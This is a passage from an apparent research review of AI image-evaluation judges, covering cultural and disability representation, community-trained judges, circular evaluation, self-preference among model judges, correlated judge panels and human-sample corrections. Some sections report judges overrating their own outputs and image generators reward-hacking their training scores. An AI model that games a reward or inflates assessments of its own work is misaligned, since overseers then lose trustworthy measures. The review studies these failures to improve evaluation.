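Real braille notetakers have either a braille keyboard or a standard QWERTY keyboard, so a picture of either can be accurate. Blind participants consistently preferred the braille keyboard, which emphasises the role of touch in their culture and fits their campaigns for more public investment in accessible technology. Better knowledge of notetakers wouldn't help a judge choose between the pictures, because the choice depends on how the community wants to appear.

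Both keyboards pass the rubric that GPT-4o applied, so this preference did not affect any score. A developer who wanted to respect the preference would also need criteria that rank acceptable pictures without rejecting any.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) found that it is hard to define which pictures people want, even within one country. They worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who wrote prompts about their own cultures, commented individually on the resulting pictures and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The title draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between a thin description of a wink (someone closes one eye) and a thick one, which explains what the wink means.

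The participants judged pictures in five ways:

- **Incorrectness:** the picture gets a real thing wrong, such as the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower.
- **Missingness:** expected features are absent, such as beaches in pictures of an island.
- **Specificity:** a detail belongs to a different region, such as the wrong style of sari.
- **Coherence:** the parts don't belong together, such as women dressed up in jewellery at a press club where women go to protest.
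- **Connotation:** the picture suggests something unwelcome, such as a Pakistan where every man has a beard.

The rubrics by Johnson and colleagues mostly cover the first three, for one object at a time. Coherence is harder to put into a list because the press club, the women and the jewellery could each be drawn correctly without fitting together. Participants sometimes couldn't explain their objection and said only that a picture had a certain "vibe". This limits rubrics whichever model applies them, because people can't write a criterion for something they can't put into words. The study didn't test any judges, so it can't show how much of this knowledge a model might learn from examples.

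Connotation is also a problem for a judge that scores pictures one by one. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant argued that women in traditional clothes represent the culture better than a small minority in Western clothes. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same thing, and that one of the four could show a woman from a modern society. If the second participant is right, the problem is the lack of variety across the set, and a judge that never sees the whole set would give all four pictures a good score.

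Mack (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, reports on eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who found that image generators repeatedly produced reductive stereotypes. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which four popular generators disproportionately showed disabled people as elderly, sad and in wheelchairs. A rubric that checks only for a wheelchair could pass a picture with all three traits.

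Who chooses the prompts also matters. Johnson and colleagues chose the objects and prompts themselves, although their team included members of each community. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (Bennett, Kane and Harrington, 2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs instead wrote and edited their own prompts, on topics and in language they preferred. This involves people before anyone has defined a good picture or decided which pictures to evaluate.

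### Training a judge on whole ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a newer project from Microsoft Research, trains a separate judge for each of three organisations without written criteria. One organisation is for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one is for people of short stature in Kenya and one is for little people in the United States. Each collected 400 photographs that show how its members want to appear. Three generators then made pictures from 100 of the photographs' descriptions, and a representative of the organisation gave each picture a single rating from 1 to 5.

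The representatives had found separate ratings difficult because they couldn't consistently judge representation apart from image quality, or decide whether a picture that infantilises a disabled person is worse than one that leaves out the disability. The Kenyan representative for people with vision impairments would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a blind pupil with both hands on a braille device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was drawn imperfectly. That device would fail the British notetaker rubric. The communities may have different priorities, but the rating also covers the whole scene and the rubric only the device.

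The team fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a small VLM, on these ratings and tested it on 90 to 120 new pictures per community. The table shows Kendall's τ, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's. Without ties, a τ of 0.50 means the judge and the representative put 75% of pairs of pictures in the same order.

| Judge | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
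| Phi-4, untrained | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4, trained on the community's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The training clearly improved Phi-4, but its lead over LLaVAScore, a VLM that rates how well a picture matches its text, isn't statistically significant for any community after correction for multiple comparisons. The new pictures also came from the same three generators, which the team had chosen because they differ in quality. Part of the gain could therefore come from recognising the better generator's style, as with the judge that Chang and Chen trained on cultural ratings.

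The only general VLM the study prompted to rate representation was the untrained Phi-4, which kept 95% to 100% of the bad pictures when the team used it as a filter. The trained versions kept 20% to 50% of the bad pictures and 69% to 90% of the good ones, a useful improvement. The study concludes that general vision-language ability isn't enough for this task, but a much stronger model might do better than Phi-4 without any training.

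Each trained judge imitates one person. The team defends this choice on the grounds that the representatives had consulted widely. One organisation ran a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 on visits to schools and other educational settings. Still, when the Kenyan representative for people with vision impairments rated some pictures again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. The trained judge reached 0.24 on the same measure. Team members had removed the most offensive pictures beforehand to protect the representatives, so the judges may not recognise such pictures.

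### Who gets a rubric

Johnson and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, and only four or five people discussed each Indian object. Participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop pictures overall and on 63% of those showing Pallanguzhi. Four other players might have produced a different rubric.

The team left out criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. This keeps a judge from enforcing one side's view, but it can also favour the majority. The rubric still forbids "decorative striped patterns", so a judge has to distinguish the red bands on a deafblind person's cane from decoration, and the rubric doesn't explain the difference.

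The largest obstacle is the time this work takes from people, which cheaper models won't reduce. The workshops took one or two hours each, but the six rubrics cover only six isolated objects, and a rubric for guide canes in the UK may not suit Tanzania. The Microsoft project took three to four months with each organisation, while training each judge took less than four hours on a single graphics processor. Johnson and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models would have to cover thousands of communities, and that their method can't be repeated on that scale.

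They suggest having a language model draft the rubric, asking community members to check it, and holding full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. The draft for the Kasavu saree would then need little more than the removal of silk, while the one for the notetaker would need a workshop. But reviewers checking for mistakes can overlook what people want. GPT-4o's draft for the notetaker accepted both kinds of keyboard, which is accurate, so a reviewer looking for errors would have no reason to mention the preference for braille.

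## When the judge is not independent of what it judges

An evaluation is circular when the judge isn't independent of what it judges. For example, GPT-4o's draft rubric for the braille notetaker wrongly required a screen. If a developer had let GPT-4o apply that draft to pictures from an image generator that also draws notetakers with screens, the pictures would have scored well. No step in the procedure would have exposed the mistake, because the same error would have shaped the pictures, the rubric and the scores.

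A judge may not be independent of a generator because the two share weights, training data or a developer, or because the judge's scores were used to train the generator. A related model may also have written the prompts or the questions. Researchers may have checked the judge only against other models, or used a biased classifier to count the results of a bias audit.

### Twelve models score one another's captions

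*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) reports the most detailed test of how VLMs judge their own output, though it tested captions rather than generated images. Twelve VLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote a one-sentence caption for each of the same 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

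A judge may give its own captions a high average score because it is biased, because it scores all captions highly, or because its captions are good. To separate these explanations, Koyama and colleagues put the averages into a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. They subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which removes differences in how highly judges score overall. They then did the same for each row, which removes differences in how highly the judges as a group rate each writer. The resulting number shows how far one judge's rating of a writer departs from the other judges' ratings of it.

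All 12 models got a positive number for their own captions, both with and without references. If each sign were a coin toss, this would happen once in 4,096 tries in either setting. With references, the numbers ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. Removing the references raised GPT-4o's number to 1.08 but lowered Gemini's to 1.84, so reference captions don't reliably reduce this bias.

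The numbers don't measure how many points a judge adds. With 12 judges, no entry can exceed √11, or about 3.3, and a judge that differs even slightly from the other eleven reaches that limit if they agree exactly. InternVL2.5-8B was therefore almost alone in rating its own captions so highly, but the inflation may have been small. A single outlier can also distort a row. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions so low that it raised the standard deviation, and without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's number for its own captions rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

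In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the image. Most judges scored the caption below their average, but Gemini gave it 100, well above its average of 76.

Some related models also favoured each other. Four of the twelve use Qwen language models. When each of these judged the other three, it favoured the model it was judging in 9 of the 12 cases, the second-highest count among all 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses part of its network and some of its training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other, so a common family isn't the only possible cause.

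Koyama and colleagues suspect that a judge overrates its own captions partly because it assigns them high probability. A model writes words that it assigns high probability, so a judge with the same weights will do the same, and earlier research found that language-model judges overrate text that is probable under their own weights. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to pictures from a separate diffusion model, because a VLM judge normally assigns probabilities to words, not pictures.

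### Favouritism, generosity and quality in one table

*EduIllustrate* (2026) tests how well language models explain school problems and write code that draws the diagrams. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both judged explanations of the same 20 problems, with these average scores out of 100.

| Explanations by | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 88.8 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.2 | 81.8 | 71.5 |
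| Average | 75.0 | 80.7 | |

Each judge ranks itself first, although Gemini's explanations score 12.7 points higher on average. Subtracting each column's average leaves 13.8 and −13.8 for the Gemini judge, and −1.1 and 1.1 for the GPT-5 judge. The row averages are now 6.35 for Gemini's explanations and −6.35 for GPT-5's. Subtracting those as well gives

| Explanations by | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
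|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +7.45 | −7.45 |
| GPT-5 | −7.45 | +7.45 |

Each judge therefore scored its own explanations 7.45 points higher than expected from the average score it gives and the average score those explanations receive. The full method also divides by the standard deviation, but with only two models that would turn every entry into +1 or −1.

*EduIllustrate* compares the scores that Gemini and GPT-5 gave the same explanations, but five models are too few to show which judge is more biased. GPT-5 ranks first of the five when it is the judge and last when Gemini is. Gemini scored its own explanations 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. The paper concludes that Gemini's self-preference is less than half as large and uses Gemini as the main judge. But GPT-5 also scored the other three models (Kimi-K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Claude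 Sonnet 4.5) an average of 4.7 points higher than Gemini did. Adjusting for that difference changes the two figures to 13.9 and 15.9, which are nearly equal. The adjustment is rough, because the difference for those three models ranged from −2.4 to 9.4 points.

The method also can't detect a bias that both judges share. Suppose both gave Gemini's explanations 10 extra points for a layout that teachers don't find helpful. The entries of 7.45 would stay the same, but Gemini's lead would grow from 12.7 to 22.7 points and look like better quality. The 12-model table has the same weakness, because subtracting the row average removes any preference that all the judges share.

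Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoid this by using human ratings to measure quality. Leaving out the terms for model families and rating criteria, their regression is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c × (1 if the text is the judge's own, otherwise 0)

In their illustration, b is 0.8, c is 0.25 and a is zero. If people rate two texts at 0.5, the judge gives its own text 0.65 and the other 0.40. They applied the method to 5,364 texts from nine language models, with each text rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts and those of related models, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own texts down.

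Self-preference is common but not universal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 text judges favoured themselves, 9 were biased against themselves and 3 showed no detectable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. Newer models can still favour themselves. For answers meant to help visually impaired people, *VIABLE* reports a self-preference rate of 94.2% for GPT-5.4 and 14.8% for the much smaller Kimi-VL-A3B.

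### Judges and images from the same company

No one seems to have repeated the 12-model test with pictures from models that both generate and judge images. The smaller comparisons available don't show self-preference. In *VIF-Bench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same pictures, including some from each company's own generators. The table averages two generators per company.

| Images by | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
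|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-Image-1 and 1.5) | 7.52 | 7.63 |
| Google (Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro) | 7.17 | 6.93 |

GPT-5 scores OpenAI's images 0.35 points higher than Google's, and Gemini scores them 0.70 points higher. If anything, each judge rates its own company's images slightly less favorably than the other judge does. How much each company's judge and generator have in common isn't public, so this comparison tests the effect of a shared developer more than that of shared weights.

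In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65.0% of the images in which a Gemini generator had added rain or snow, 21 to 22 points below the three-judge average of about 86%. It also accepted only 43.8% of all images, 20 points below the three-judge average. Its general strictness therefore explains practically the whole gap, and the result is little evidence that a judge is harder on images from its own company's generator.

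Changing the judge can greatly change a ranking even when self-preference is not the cause. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked one system for drawing scientific diagrams last, with a score of 18.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked it first, with 56.5. The system draws with GPT Image 2, which, like GPT-6 Astra, is an OpenAI model, so self-preference would have pushed the scores the other way. The diagrams often contained loose or disconnected arrows, which GPT-6 Astra treated as disqualifying and Gemini overlooked.

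A shared component may matter more than a shared developer. Yang and Lin (2024), in *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, studied systems that find a suitable image for a section of a Wikipedia article. Assessors from the US standards agency NIST had rated 9,818 pairs of images and sections. Yang and Lin had CLIPScore, two LLaVA models and GPT-4V rate the same pairs, and then scored 16 sets of search results with each set of ratings. They compared CLIP-based systems with the rest using

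relative difference = 2 × (CLIP-based average − others' average) / (CLIP-based average + others' average)

The last column of the table shows this as a ratio of the two averages. The scores measure the quality of each system's top ten results.

| Source of the ratings | Relative difference (%) | CLIP-based average divided by others' |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 114.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4V | 64.0 | 1.9 |
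| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.5 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55.8 | 1.8 |
| People | −11.7 | 0.9 |

Human assessors rated the CLIP-based systems slightly lower than the others, but CLIPScore rated them almost four times as high. Yang and Lin call the bias of the other three judges slight, but those judges still rated the CLIP-based systems nearly twice as high as the rest. One possible reason is that LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from CLIP. Yang and Lin believe GPT-4V does too, though OpenAI hasn't published its design. However, all the judges agreed poorly with the assessors, so they may also have favoured CLIP-based systems for some other reason, such as overrating images that match the text superficially.

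The two-way table can miss this bias. In a table of only these four judges, the CLIP-based systems' advantage would have looked like higher quality, and only the human ratings show otherwise.

### Training and grading with the same kind of judge

The most direct form of circular evaluation is grading a generator with the same score used to train it. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured its effect with human labels. Other researchers had trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's detector as the reward, raising its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. On 398 new prompts, Bhatnagar compared one image from the trained version with the image that the VLM InternVL3.5-8B selected as the best of 16 from the original.

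A detector, a VLM and a group of people then judged the same images. The detector applies GenEval's rules and CLIP colour check but finds objects with a different model. The VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, resembles the one that had made the selection. The people didn't know which generator had made an image.

| Judged by | Original, best of 16 (% correct) | Trained, one image (% correct) | Lead of the trained version (points) |
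|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | 5.5 |
| Detector, similar to the reward | 59.5 | 70.4 | 10.8 |
| VLM, similar to the selector | 77.1 | 76.6 | −0.5 |

The detector doubled the lead that people saw, and the VLM erased it. Their error rates explain how. A judge's score for a set of images is

share passed = (share correct × pass rate for correct images) + (share wrong × pass rate for wrong images)

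The detector passed 89.7% of the trained version's correct images but only 78.9% of the original's. The VLM passed 95.0% of the correct images from both, but it also passed 18.8% of the trained version's incorrect images and 34.7% of the original's. Humans judged 70.4% of the original's images correct, so the VLM's score for the original is 0.704 × 95.0% + 0.296 × 34.7%, or 77%.

The VLM's error comes from how the images were selected. The first VLM picked each image over 15 others, so any wrong images it chose tend to have errors that VLMs miss. A judge can therefore be accurate on random images and still do badly on images that a similar judge has selected.

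The detector's error came mainly from colour prompts, where the judge and the reward use the same CLIP classifier. But replacing the classifier didn't remove the imbalance, so the shared classifier doesn't fully explain it. The sample was also modest, and after correction for the study's many tests, only the VLM's difference from the human result remains statistically significant.

Training did improve the images, but the circularity made the improvement look larger than it was. On prompts with everyday objects that the reward can't recognise, the share of images that both automatic judges passed rose from 67.1% to 92.8% after training. In a second human check, on new images, people again put the trained version ahead, by 6.5 points.

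In other cases the score goes up while the pictures get worse. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this for generators trained on HPSv2 and on UnifiedReward. The rewards kept rising as the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style or became severely oversaturated, and in one run the quality began to collapse after about 160 steps. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt and gives each one an advantage that determines how strongly to reinforce it:

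advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would get the same advantages if the gaps between the scores were a hundred times larger. A difference that no person would notice can therefore affect training as much as an obvious one. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs and rewards each for its share of wins, which made training more stable.

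The reward can also miss an obvious violation of the prompt. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Grading this generator with HPSv3 would therefore count the faulty picture as an improvement.

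Researchers can reduce the problem by grading with scores they didn't train on. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks training with several measures of appearance and several of faithfulness to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses a separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and checks it against human votes. The paper's own trained generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, won all six comparisons with other versions according to both the judge and the human votes. People chose it over a version trained on ImageReward in 95.5% of pairs but over the untrained original in only 55.9%, so training on ImageReward had apparently made the pictures worse.

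Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, train a single VLM to rewrite users' prompts, using its own scores of the resulting images as the reward. This saves the cost of human labels, and they report better results than competing methods on two datasets. But if the VLM overrates images with dramatic lighting, for example, it can learn to add dramatic lighting to prompts, and nothing in the training loop would correct this bias.

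### When models write the questions or check the judge

Swapping the judge is a common test for circularity, but it doesn't change the questions. *MDMR-Bench* replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 but kept the checklists that Gemini had written. The top three stayed the same, which the paper takes as evidence against favouritism within a model family. The result suggests that Gemini's verdicts weren't decisive, but it can't show whether Gemini's questions suited Google's generators. For example, if a checklist for a Hindu wedding omits the sacred fire, the new judge won't check for it either.

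*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), an audit of stereotypes in generated images, made a similar check. Because Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 had helped build the test, an outside model, InternVL3, scored a subset of it. GPT Image 2 and Qwen-Image remained the two most biased generators, in the same order, and only two nearly tied generators changed places. Qwen3-VL evidently hadn't favored Qwen-Image, which belongs to the same model family. The ranking is more reliable than the scores for individual images. On those, InternVL3's scores correlated at only 0.42 and 0.55 with those of the two models that helped build the test, while those two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.64.

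Researchers also use models to validate other models. *MultiBanana* (2025) reports positive correlations between GPT's and Gemini's scores and presents them as evidence that its criteria are "well-defined and consistent". The correlations support consistency, but they can't establish that the scores are right, because two judges that both overlook a fault, or both reward bright colours, will also agree.

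Nayak and colleagues tested VIEScore on pictures from ten countries and had four language models mark its written explanations. One of the four, GPT-4o, had written those explanations. The average mark was 2.19 out of 5, and the team reviewed 100 of the marks by hand. Self-preference would have raised the average, so it can't explain why it is so low. It is a more serious concern for the later rise to 2.37 under new instructions, because GPT-4o could have produced that rise alone by increasing the marks it gave by an average of 0.72 points.

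Nayak and colleagues' test of longer prompts is more clearly circular. They took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country, 200 in all, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to add details such as objects, family members and setting. They then generated images with FLUX.1-dev and rated them with VIEScore. The average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4, which they interpret as a sign that the added details help generators meet cultural expectations. VIEScore was the best judge they had, but they had found its correlation with human raters to be only about 0.3, and they report no human ratings for the new images.

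The improvement may well be real, since a generator is more likely to draw a sacred fire if the prompt mentions one, but its size is uncertain. The instructions for expanding the prompts also called for an artistic style and suggested "cinematic, warm lighting", and changes in lighting alone can raise a VLM's score. Even before the expansion, VIEScore gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 to pictures from some of the worst prompts in the collection, so it was already missing many faults or giving them little weight.

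Circularity can also arise in how an outcome is measured. The audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, for example, used CLIP-based race labels. If the judge and the classifier share an error, it could make the person appear to have changed, or hide a real change.

### A judge may have good reason to prefer itself

A strong model may choose its own output because that output is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Eleven language models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. In the mathematics test, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own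 was the correct one 97% of the time.

When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was correct, the same model still chose its own in 86% of cases. The two figures are compatible because such cases are rare. Suppose a model compares 1,000 pairs with one correct answer each, and its own is correct in 960. If it chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, it is right in 97% of the 994 cases where it chooses itself, but wrong in 85% of the 40 where it should choose the rival. Self-preference therefore causes the most errors when a judge compares itself with a model that is as good or better. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge write out longer reasoning before its verdict reduced the problem.

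Checking an image can also be easier than drawing it. According to *UniCorn* (2026), models that both process and generate images can often describe what is wrong with a picture but can't draw the scene correctly. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found a persistent gap between understanding images and generating them in nine such models. A model can therefore be useful for criticizing its own pictures.

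The argument works for mistakes that the model can recognise. A model may draw a horse with five legs despite having learned that horses have four, and it could then catch the error. But if it draws a notetaker with a screen, it may have learned that notetakers have screens, in which case checking its own picture won't help. *UniCorn* also measures consistency by having a model turn a text into an image and back into a text. A model that has learned something false about an object could pass this test perfectly, because it would draw the wrong object and then give it the intended name.

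### When a panel of judges helps

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the effect of each judge's bias toward its own output. If five judges have equal weight and each adds ten points to its own output, the panel adds only two points to that output. Koyama and colleagues built such a panel, Pomms, from GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. They fitted the weights to human ratings of captions, and chose this combination because its self-preference was closest to zero among those they tried.

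| Judge | Self-preference | Agreement with people, Nebula | Agreement with people, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| The same two and Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| All five | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The agreement columns show Kendall's τ, multiplied by 100, on two collections of human ratings. The five-member panel nearly eliminated measured self-preference. Its agreement with human ratings matched GPT-4o's on one collection but was 2.5 points lower on the other. A panel of three may be the better compromise. The panel of two had more self-preference than GPT-4o alone because InternVL2.5-8B added a large bias of its own.

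Koyama and colleagues measured the panel's self-preference with the same two-way table, so a preference shared by all the judges would again go undetected. The comparison with human ratings partly makes up for this, but only for captions.

A panel of judges stops helping when its members make the same mistakes. If three judges each assess 80% of images correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct for 89.6% of images (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all fail on the same images, the majority is correct for 80%, the same as a single judge. For example, if none of the three has learned that a particular wedding ceremony includes a sacred fire, all three will accept an image that leaves it out.

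Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels are from independence. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per item. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

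Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 (1/0.39). The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On another set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%, because the weaker judges outvoted it. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the correlation.

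*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for a panel that checks labels for online products, where 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can help even when its judges' errors are correlated. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than adding another from the same family, but judges from different families are still far from independent.

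Requiring two judges to agree isn't always safer. Seo tried this when VLMs chose among pictures for cultural prompts. The 4-billion-parameter judge's choices often depended on the order of the pictures, so keeping only the choices that stayed the same after reordering worked well. Requiring agreement with a weaker second judge kept the wrong choices. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, which had almost no order bias, the reordering filter mostly discarded good choices.

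The estimates of effective votes come from other tasks, and there seem to be no comparable figures for judges of generated images. *Whose Values Are Generated?* gives some indication, since its three VLMs agreed with one another much more than with people. Part of their agreement must therefore have come from shared tendencies, such as picking a winner when people saw no difference. A fourth VLM with the same tendencies would have added little new information.

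## What a small human sample can correct

Human raters can expose an error that all the model judges share, which adding more judges can't do. If people rate a small random sample of the images, a developer can estimate how far off a judge is on average and correct its score for the whole collection.

### The correction and its variance

Suppose the judge scores N pictures from a generator. The judge and human raters both score another n pictures, drawn at random from the same generator and the same kind of prompts. With f for the judge's score of a picture and y for the raters' score,

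corrected average = average of f over the N pictures + average of (y − f) over the n rated pictures

If the judge's average is 64 and the raters score the sample 5 points higher than the judge does, the corrected average is 69.

If the judge's long-run average is F and the raters' is Y, the first term has expected value F and the second has expected value Y − F, so their sum has expected value Y. F cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is far too harsh, rewards bright colours or scores at random. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) built a general method on this idea that also covers medians and regression coefficients. They note that for averages, the formula is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

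The cancellation fails if the rated pictures aren't a random sample, for instance because someone picked the odd-looking ones. It also fails if the developer uses the same ratings to improve the judge, because the judge's errors on those pictures will then be smaller than elsewhere. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes a way to use the ratings for both purposes. The developer splits them into parts, trains on all but one part, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part.

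The two samples are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = σ²(y − f) / n + σ²(f) / N

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Judge scores are easy to collect, so N can be large enough to make the second term negligible. The first term depends on how much the judge's error varies from picture to picture, not on its average size. If a judge always scores exactly 30 points too low, one human-rated picture is enough to correct it. Correcting an erratic judge takes many rated pictures, even if its scores are right on average.

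Without the judge, the variance would be σ²(y) / n. A weak judge can increase it. If the judge's and raters' scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, then σ²(y − f) equals 2(1 − ρ) × σ²(y), so the correction is less precise than the ratings alone whenever ρ is below 0.5. VIEScore's correlation with raters on cultural pictures was about 0.30, which, with equal spread, would give 1.4 times the variance of the ratings alone.

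*PPI++* (2023) reduces this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = average of y over the n pictures + λ × (average of f over the N pictures − average of f over the n pictures)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. When N is large, the best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, and the variance of the estimate becomes σ²(y) × (1 − ρ²) / n. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 therefore saves 64% of the ratings, but one with a correlation of 0.30 saves only 9%.

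Even the 9% is optimistic, because the developer has to estimate λ from the ratings. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, this estimation adds variance. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the raters' then always makes the result worse, and any other judge helps only above a minimum sample size.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a further limit for right-or-wrong verdicts. If the judge is right less often than the model it evaluates, no correction can save more than half of the human ratings. For a generator that draws 93% of its prompts correctly, a judge would have to be right on more than 93% of the pictures to beat this limit. In their tests, the savings were below half.

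### A false gap between two groups

Suppose a generator has drawn 90,000 Norwegian kitchens and 10,000 Nepali ones, and raters would give both groups an average of 70 out of 100. The judge is accurate on the Norwegian kitchens and 12 points too harsh on the Nepali ones. (These numbers are invented.)

In a random sample of 1,000 pictures, about 900 are Norwegian and 100 Nepali, so raters score the pictures an average of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 points, higher than the judge does. Adding 1.2 points to every score corrects the overall average from 68.8 to 70.0, but it doesn't change the gap between the two groups.

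| | Norwegian kitchens | Nepali kitchens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' true average | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| Judge's average | 70.0 | 58.0 | 12 |
| After one pooled correction | 71.2 | 59.2 | 12 |
| After a separate correction for each group | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0 |

Separate corrections apply the same formula within each group. The last row shows their expected values, and a real sample would miss them by a few points. Ignoring the small term for the judge's average, the number of ratings a group needs is

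n = (1.96 × σ(y − f) / margin of error)²

Suppose that within each group the standard deviation is 20 for the raters' scores, 16 for the judge's and 12 for the difference between them, which implies a correlation of 0.8. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 139 ratings, compared with 385 without the judge. With the judge's term included, Norwegian kitchens still need 139 ratings, and Nepali kitchens, which are nine times rarer, need only 142.

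A developer who samples from the whole collection would need about 1,420 ratings to get 142 Nepali kitchens, and about 14,200 if Nepali kitchens made up only 1% of the pictures. Sorting the pictures by group first and sampling within each group takes far fewer ratings. The gap between the two groups' averages is less certain than either average. If each average has a margin of 2 points, the margin for the gap is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 280 to 290 ratings per group.

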